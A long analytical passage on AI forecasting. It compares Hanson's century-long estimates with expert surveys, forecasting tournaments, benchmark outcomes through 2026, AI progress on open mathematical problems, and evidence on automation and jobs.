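The last two groups add up to more than 107, so the published counts must overlap or contain an error. By the respondents' figures, machine learning as a whole would also reach human level 12 years before its typical part, even though the whole should not get there until its parts have.

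Respondents to the 2016 survey were also more likely to see acceleration. Sixty-seven percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10 percent said it had been faster in the first half. Of the nine people in Hanson's sample who addressed the point, 44 percent saw acceleration. The 36-year figure puts human-level AI in 2056, the same as the median date respondents to the 2016 survey gave when asked directly. The two types of question therefore gave the same date in the larger sample, without the mismatch that had puzzled Grace.

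Hanson replied in February 2020 that he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field, and asked AI Impacts to filter its sample the same way. AI Impacts did so and arrived at 142 years. The filter accounts for much of the gap, but it leaves only eight people, and their median is still well under half of Hanson's. Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of subfields, since the survey of machine learning researchers included nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

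In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson explained why he trusts veteran researchers. He said that people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something abstract and distant, so someone may be sure of a happy marriage in general but much less sure that a particular relationship will survive the next week. An AI researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years knows which ones have seen no progress. Newcomers are more likely to see a system like AlphaGo and conclude that the field has almost reached its goal.

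But accelerating progress would also produce this pattern. The median career among the 2016 respondents was six years, so most of them had seen little except the years when deep learning took over their field. If someone six years into a career reported 13 percent progress, that rate would imply another 40 years. Veterans' careers include slower decades, which lower their average rate of progress. AI Impacts mentions both explanations, that newcomers overrate what they have seen and that most of the progress was recent. The survey alone is not enough to tell them apart.

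### Growing inputs

A more basic objection is that extrapolating at a constant rate assumes research continues as before, including the growth in computing. Computing became much cheaper in the twenty years before Hanson's first answers. If the amount available to researchers doubled every two years, it grew about a thousandfold over that time. Extending the line for another 372 years assumes a further thousandfold increase every twenty years, which would multiply computing by 1,000^18.6, or about 10^56.

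No computer could come near that. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation, so engineers are unlikely to need that much. More likely, the experts' percentages do not rise in a straight line, and the last tenfold increases in computing close far more of the gap than the first ones did. The 2016 survey's estimates of several decades have a milder version of the same problem, because spending on the largest systems was growing much too fast to continue for thirty years.

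Hanson can answer that his forecast was conditional. His 2012 estimate held only "at current rates of progress," and in 2019 he told AI Impacts that past experience is relevant only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. He can also point out that computing was already growing exponentially from 1992 to 2012, yet the people he asked in 2012 reported no acceleration in progress. If exponential growth in computing had produced only steady progress, a slowdown in hardware growth would delay human-level AI.

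This is a good reply for the period before 2012, but companies then began to spend far more on training, and computing for the largest systems grew faster than cheaper hardware alone would have allowed. In the same interview, Hanson cited an analysis of Go programs in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend by date but on trend for the computing it used. If progress follows computing, a forecaster should extrapolate computing, and needs to estimate how quickly it will grow. Saying "at current rates" leaves that question open, though most people who read "at least a century" wanted to know the answer.

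Growth in computing could slow again. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as a function of training computation and algorithms, and derives that its growth should be proportional to growth in computation. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend suggests. The delays are longer for longer tasks and stricter reliability standards. The model assumes that better algorithms also depend on computing, so it excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through software alone. Completing month-long tasks half the time is well short of human-level AI, but the four-year delay for this milestone is far shorter than the centuries that Hanson's sample implied.

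### Describing a video in 2012 and 2026

One example in Hanson's 2012 post allows a rough check. The most impressive demonstration he saw at the conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. *Video In Sentences Out* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2012) describes it in detail. Detectors searched every frame for 25 kinds of object, such as people, cars and balls, and a tracker linked the detections into paths. For each of 48 verbs, statistical models compared the movement and posture in the clip with training examples. The program then filled in a template for the most likely verbs, using a total vocabulary of 118 words, and produced sentences such as "The upright person hit the big ball."

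Barbu and colleagues tested it on 749 clips averaging about 15 seconds, with three sentences for each clip. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of the sentences true and found that 7.9 percent described a salient event. About half the clips had at least one true sentence. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is."

Models now write video captions of several hundred words in unrestricted English. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), Cen, Li and colleagues asked trained people to label details that are easy to miss, had a model draft the caption, and then asked the people to correct it. They divided the work this way because writing 200 to 400 accurate words from scratch was demanding even for trained experts. Without extra training, the models described people, objects and settings well, but they were weaker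 on movement and camera work and sometimes confused left with right or invented objects. Untrained people also made many mistakes, such as describing events out of order or mistaking a zoom for a moving camera.

Benchmark scores also show large gains with room for more. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) report results on a test that uses only a video's caption to answer questions about the video. Captions from Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was no longer the company's newest model, addressed 83 percent of the questions and led to correct answers on 70 percent. On another benchmark, which compares the events in a caption with a reference description, the same model scored only 43 percent for precision and 39 percent for recall.

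None of these figures is on the same scale as the 26.7 percent from 2012, so they do not give an exact share of the distance covered, but they are enough to test the forecast. At 5 to 10 percent every twenty years, the field should have moved a further 3.5 to 7 percent of the way to human level in fourteen years. It has moved far more than that, from short template sentences that were usually false to long captions that rival an untrained person's on many details. The comparison also meets Hanson's rule, since describing videos was an established goal in 2012 and he picked the example himself.

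Video is only one subfield, and a median across a dozen could still be accurate if one progressed much faster than expected. But language also progressed faster. Cardie's estimate of 20 percent, the highest anyone gave for a subfield still short of human level, implied another 80 years from 2013. Twelve years later, GPT-4.5 passed Turing's five-minute test. Short conversations are only part of language processing, but researchers in 1993 would have considered that ability a long way off.

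## Surveys and forecasting panels since 2016

Most early forecasts of AI came from people who had chosen to publish them. Survey researchers avoid some of this selection bias by asking a whole field the same questions. AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In the first round, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers and 352 answered. The respondents differed little from a sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country. The fourth round had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

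### From answers to a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey whose main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. It exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents give a date for feasibility even if nobody would adopt the technology, and they assume that science continues without major disruption.

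Half of them name the years by which they would give it a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half give their probabilities for set dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability rising over time. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and then averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, the group's forecast is

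F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 percent. A smaller group of respondents answers a similar question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
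| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2061 date for 2016 is five years later than the median respondent's own date of 2056 because it comes from averaging whole curves. The choice of average matters, since a plain average barely changes when a low estimate falls tenfold. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) gives an example in which one expert puts an event at 10 percent. If a second expert says 1 percent, the average is 5.5 percent, and if the second says 0.1 percent, it is 5.05 percent. The fitted curves are also imprecise, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters and so often misses one of the three points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski found, however, that better-fitting curves barely changed the group's dates.

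### The thirteen-year shift

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues gave answers similar to everyone else's, so the change in who took part probably does not explain the shift.

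After a year of surprising advances in chatbots, researchers revised their answers about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or playing computer games, far less than their answer to the most abstract question. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later since then. The task dates changed less partly because respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left those dates less room to move.

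### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 respondents who considered jobs gave a date 69 years later than those who considered tasks, even though jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. In the raw 2023 answers, among respondents who named years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years ahead for tasks and 70 for jobs.

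Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for jobs than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The people asked about jobs had also just considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

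These gaps support Hanson's distrust of what people say about abstract and distant events. If researchers had a well-founded model of AI progress, they should not give dates seventy years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same event. The job dates are close to Hanson's median of roughly 2150, but this is weak support for his forecast because the inconsistency discredits the late answer as much as the early one. Adamczewski found that the task date was reported far more widely than the job date, and he combined the two. The combined forecast gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, even odds by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. That range is probably a fairer summary of what the field believed in 2023 than any single year.

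### Forecasts with deadlines

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI for 2047 or 2116, but the surveys also asked about nearer milestones, and some of those dates have passed. In 2016 researchers gave AI even odds of outperforming people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026 and truck driving by 2027. Chatbots were writing competent school essays within months of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, more than three years early. AI translation reached the forecast level roughly on time, at least for widely spoken languages, and the truck-driving date is still a year away. The 2022 respondents more clearly underestimated the pace of progress. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI reached earlier than they had forecast and none that it reached later.

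Forecasting tournaments are a stricter test because participants commit to probabilities for precisely defined outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent records on mostly geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI, covering scores on three language-model benchmarks and the date when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent probability, and experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

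The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their misses on AI therefore did not come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

The AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 drew 421 people, mostly through the Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open.

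| Measure | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
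| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group forecast benchmarks well, with one forecast too high, two almost exact and two too low. The large miss was revenue, which even this enthusiastic group put at about half its true level. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected them later. In the tournament, too, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are therefore little reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2050.

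*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a larger continuing effort in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its panelists have repeatedly been too cautious about near-term capabilities. In late 2025, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, so a little luck could have moved the score a lot, but the best score kept rising.

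In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability that any AI would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The longest horizon measured was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both medians for the end of the year.

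### A story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, tried a less orthodox method in August 2021. He wrote his essay "What 2026 Looks Like" as a year-by-year story, repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be after the previous one. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo foresaw chatbot hype in 2023, American restrictions on selling chips to China (which he dated two years too late), and a shift around 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering. He predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant and that AI would not yet have raised economic growth. His worst misses concerned propaganda and chips. He expected Western liberals and conservatives to be using entirely separate technology by now, and new chip factories to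 ease the shortage by 2024.

Kokotajlo mostly took an inside view in his essay, reasoning from what language models could already do, though he also extrapolated trends in model size. His forecast did better than most others of its time. But it is a single essay that people now discuss because it did well, and Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky with the exact years. A fair test of his method would need a set of such essays, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

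### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked AI forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

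Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of the panel. He forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On the hard programming problems, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year earlier. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October.

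Forecasts of revenue were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

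The largest errors were about what the best systems can do and how much customers would pay for them. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, so the errors were not a general failure to take AI seriously.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and some of them overlap. Models score higher on both FrontierMath and the programming benchmark when they use long chains of reasoning, so one improvement in reasoning models could have pushed scores above both forecasts. The scorecard is better evidence that people missed a particular acceleration than that they always underestimate AI.

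### Open problems in mathematics

The biggest miss was in mathematics. The 2023 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives an aggregate answer of 27 years, or about 2050, and 22 years for theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. Todd reports that the median for solving an open problem was about 2054 in December 2024, no earlier than in the 2023 survey.

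OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers had expected the first such result to take nearly thirty years, but it took 21 months, about a seventeenth of that time. Simon and Newell had made the opposite error about chess, which took four times as long as they predicted.

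A median of 2054 still allowed for 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, even odds by 2054 would have left about a 4 percent chance by September 2026. But other groups were surprised too. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the LEAP experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them giving 81 percent and another quarter only 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was stricter, requiring AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035.

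Todd had given the breakthrough a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. This was a reasonable inside-view argument, and many sceptics shared it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became one of the few to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

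The results unsettled mathematicians as well as forecasters. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reported that a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest problems, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between their discipline and the technology industry. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier he and his sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as the time to panic. He criticised people who now say they never doubted it and pick a new test.

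### From too early to too late

Most of the recent errors are too pessimistic, whereas the famous errors of the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic. Some of this reversal comes from which errors can be detected so far. By 2012 a prediction of human-level AI could be proved wrong only by being too early, because human-level AI had not arrived. In 2026 a forecast that AI will solve a great mathematical problem in 2054 can be proved wrong only if AI solves it sooner, and forecasts that turn out too early will take longer to expose. Forecasts of a quantity on a set date allow a fairer comparison because they can miss in either direction. These have also been too pessimistic, but less so. Results were above expectations on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, most of Todd's benchmarks and the revenue forecasts, while the AI Digest's forecasters were close on most benchmarks and too high on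 one.

The forecasters have also changed. Simon and Minsky were leaders of the field speaking in public, whereas the recent surveys include thousands of researchers who would never have volunteered a date. The closest counterparts to Simon and Minsky today are the heads of AI companies, who Todd says still err toward optimism. Their errors are months rather than decades, but they are also forecasting much shorter periods.

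The rest of the reversal is probably real. AI began to improve faster around 2024, and people who had learned from earlier disappointments discounted the change. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between it and the older trend, but the faster trend continued.

### Was it the outside view?

Superforecasters learn to start from base rates, but the 2022 tournament suggests that their poor showing on AI was not a failure of the outside view. Across all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules are crude outside views, and they did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result does not show how they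 would have done on AI alone. It does show why a good forecaster learns to expect little change, a habit that works well in geopolitics but badly when a quantity doubles several times a year.

The time-horizon forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.5 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's original estimate based on models from 2019 to early 2025. Doubling every four months, nearer to the recent pace, would have given about 6.4 hours. Both calculations are outside views of the same data, but they use different amounts of it. Deciding how much of the past to include is a choice of reference class, the first step in Kahneman and Tversky's procedure.

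Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that on a benchmark with exponential progress, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 10 percent in a year, a forecaster who adds another 8 points will expect 18 percent the next year, while one who expects it to multiply by five again will predict 50 percent.

The low revenue forecasts are harder to explain by the choice of trend alone. Many of the AI Digest's respondents explicitly assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year. Epoch AI calculates that tripling even an up-to-date starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion, 4.8 times the starting figure. A forecaster needed some reason to expect growth to speed up, such as knowing how useful the next coding tools would be, which is inside-view information.

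Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by about twice as much as experts did. They now expect an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expect it by 2030. Both groups give an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that AI exists that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Including the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century moves the experts' median to about 2057. Forecasters trained in base rates were slow to see the acceleration, but they revised their forecasts when they had new data and kept using the same method.

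## Past booms, automation and jobs

Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do by 2026 but correctly predicted that it would have little effect on employment. Hanson thinks jobs and income are the better measure of progress, partly because people have many times expected new machines to cause mass unemployment, and it has never happened.

In the 1820s, some people feared that the machines of the industrial revolution would take every job. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Hanson listed later bursts of excitement and concern in the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 2010s, and put them roughly thirty years apart. That interval is loose, since the gaps on his list are often closer to twenty years, and he told AI Impacts in 2019 that the previous boom came in the 1990s. In response to the 1960s alarm, President Johnson set up a national commission on technology. Freeman, Ganguli and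 Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, compared that alarm to the 2010s, when many reports warned that robots would take people's jobs even as employment steadily recovered.

Hanson treats these episodes as a reference class. He said on the podcast that if people have forecast a revolution five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right this time is perhaps no more than one in five. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a similar answer of 1/(5 + 2), or about 14 percent. Hanson granted that a one-in-five chance could still deserve attention.

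But a string of false alarms would also come before a real revolution, as would failed predictions of human-level AI. Counting booms also means treating them all as equally promising, so Hanson looked for signs that the latest one was different. He said technology shares had risen less dramatically over the previous ten years than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and that the AI boom was near its tail end, or at least past its peak. The Future of Life Institute released the episode on November 24, 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

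### Large pipes and small pipes

Hanson had made a more detailed case against the boom in a 2016 blog post, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, which opens with an example about pipes. Suppose the world spends $90 billion a year on small pipes and $10 billion on the largest. An invention that halves the cost of the largest pipes saves $5 billion, while one that takes 10 percent off the cost of every pipe saves $10 billion. The large-pipe invention makes for better demonstrations and gets more press, but it is worth less because most of the money is spent on small pipes.

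Hanson thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, worked best on the largest prediction problems, where data was plentiful, and needed skilled staff. Most firms had plenty of data they barely used, but in his view most of the value in prediction came from simple methods applied to small datasets. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that thought they wanted advanced machine learning really needed cleaner data and linear regression, a basic statistical method that fits a straight line to data. Better predictions were often not worth much to a firm, or using them would have meant reorganizing the business. Managers who followed the fashion were pushing staff to try deep learning on small problems that older methods handled better. Hanson thought the resulting losses might outweigh the gains from a few big successes.

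The post was a reply to people who expected the technology to transform the economy. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerization, "perhaps over the next decade or two." In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of a book by Martin Ford, Hanson (2015) objected that this figure came mainly from Frey and Osborne's subjective labels. They had marked 30 kinds of job as automatable and 40 as not, with almost no explanation.

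In 2016 Hanson also argued that if a technology were about to do half of all work, it would be worth a substantial share of the world economy, so early users should already be earning large new revenues in many industries. He was hearing that most attempts to use deep learning produced less value than the old methods. He thought self-driving cars might be an exception, but even if they displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be within the historical range of job automation. To clearly exceed that range, automation would have to eliminate ten more occupations of that size in the same period. He concluded that deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades and that, insofar as the boom rested on such hopes, it "must soon bust."

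The boom did not bust. Hanson's description of firms in 2016 was reasonable, but he treated the need for data and specialists as a lasting feature of the technology. A developer now trains a language model once, on an enormous amount of text, and a customer with no data or specialists can use it by typing a request, so the technology is now practical for small uses as well as large ones.

Hanson has made several other predictions that people can now check. In 2015 he reported two bets about the US economy, at odds of 12 to 1 and 20 to 1, which imply he was at least 92 and 95 percent confident. He later bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years.

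| Year stated | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Labor's share of US income will not fall below 40 percent by 2025 | Right |
| 2015 | Computer and electronics hardware will not exceed 5 percent of US GDP by 2025 | Right |
| 2016 | The AI boom will soon bust | Wrong |
| 2016 | Deep learning will not remake the world economy within two decades | Open until 2036 |
| 2022 | The AI boom is near its end, or past its peak | Wrong |
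| 2022 | Products like GPT-3 will earn less than $1 billion | Wrong |

Hanson's two predictions about the whole economy have been correct, but he has been wrong about the AI industry. The two correct predictions were fairly safe. Labor's share of income was well above half in 2015, so he could have lost that bet only in an upheaval.

### Twenty years of job ratings

In his review of Ford's book, Hanson gave another reason to expect gradual change. Suppose computers can take over a job once enough computing power for it becomes cheap enough. The price of computing had fallen exponentially for seventy years, while computers had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. Each halving of the price must therefore have let computers take over roughly the same number of jobs, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect a much larger number to follow soon.

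But that record covers only the jobs that computers have already reached. Bookkeepers, programmers, paralegals and customer service agents all spend much of their day reading and writing. If one model became good enough at both, many of these jobs could become possible to automate at the same time.

Hanson also wrote that he would like to see how fast automation had displaced jobs in the past, because an unusually high and rising rate would be worth noticing. He later did such a study with Keller Scholl, then a graduate student. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) uses data from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. The data comprise 1,505 expert reports of how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019, along with ratings of many other features of those jobs. The journal Economics Letters published a shorter version of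 the paper in 2020.

Hanson's *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020) examines what distinguishes heavily automated jobs from the rest. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation in how automated jobs were. The 25 most informative job features explained about 55 percent, and adding the other measures improved the prediction very little. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another predictor was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both are typical of traditional mechanical automation.

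Scholl and Hanson found that the same job features best predicted automation throughout the twenty years they studied. If a new kind of automation had been spreading, different features should have become important predictors. For example, software that reads documents should have raised the automation ratings of office jobs where machines don't set the pace.

They also found no significant change in the average level of automation, but this result is less secure. Hanson's *Automation* (2019), a blog post with a long extract from the paper's conclusion, includes the caveat that the experts' standards may have drifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might seem ordinary in 2019, so automation could have increased greatly without raising the ratings. The features of the jobs did become more suitable for automation, by enough to predict a rise in automation of about a third of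 a standard deviation. Hanson suggested that this may be because neighboring tasks had become automated.

Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose workers or pay. Only one of the six statistical terms used to test for such effects was significant, and it linked more automation to higher employment. Six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one false positive, so this is not much evidence that automation creates jobs. The average can also hide losses in some jobs, and Hanson accepted that there might be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots.

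Scholl and Hanson's data cannot support their conclusion that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution does come, because they found no such revolution in the twenty years they studied. When machines take over one occupation at a time, people can move to others, but that would be much harder if machines took over most occupations within a few years.

The original data also end before large language models came into wide use. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to his post saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed the results much. That extends the study to about 2024. But the original 1,505 reports amount to fewer than two per job over twenty years. At that pace, five more years would add about 380 reports, fewer than one for every two jobs, and some would date from before ChatGPT. Ratings collected this slowly could easily miss a change that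 began in 2023.

### Jobs in late 2026

People are more alarmed about automation now than in the 2010s. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 70 percent of Americans in a March 2026 poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. It also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who expects AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

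US employment figures show nothing on that scale. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. A low unemployment rate alone cannot rule out an effect from AI, because someone who loses a job to AI and stops looking for another does not count as unemployed.

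But AI does not seem to be the main cause of the weak hiring. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector Rainey lists, and a language model cannot clean rooms or wait tables. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

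By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in $100 billion a year from customers. That is a hundred times the amount in Hanson's bet with Tabarrok, but less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world economy. Hanson's own milestone, the point at which computers and software earn as much as human workers, remains far away.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to change work slowly, for reasons other than limits on its abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and other inventions whose economic effects took a long time to spread. Despite the word "normal", they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that this account holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.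 Even then, he said, no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He did expect future jobs to be radically different, and noted that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt before most other people.

### What employment can and cannot show

Hanson has good reason for his choice of measure. People care about AI largely because of what it might do to their work and income, and demonstrations and benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of that. Employment forecasts based on demonstrations in 1965, 1985 or 2016 would have been badly wrong.

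But employment changes only after firms have bought a technology, learned to use it and reorganized around it. Suppose the share of work that AI can do doubles every year and firms take three years to catch up. AI would then do an eighth of the work it could do. By the time it was doing 5 percent of all work, it would be capable of 40 percent, and about sixteen months later it would be capable of all of it. These numbers are invented, but employment data would give little warning with any steady doubling and fixed delay. Hanson partly conceded this on the podcast when he said indirect measures can give earlier warnings, which more direct ones should later confirm.

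Employment figures are the right test of the claim that AI has already transformed the labor market, and so far that claim is wrong. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will reach human level, because they look the same whether AI cannot do a job or firms have not yet adopted it. Unemployment was still low when AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, decades before most researchers had expected. Hanson's evidence from jobs therefore supports his doubts about mass unemployment in the 2010s far better than it supports his forecast that human-level AI is a century away.

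Scholl and Hanson's test of which job features predict automation could detect a change earlier than total employment figures would. If language models are starting to automate office work, automation ratings should rise first in jobs that involve a lot of writing and analysis, even while those workers keep their jobs. The test would need much more frequent ratings than O*NET provided.

### Insurance against robots taking most jobs

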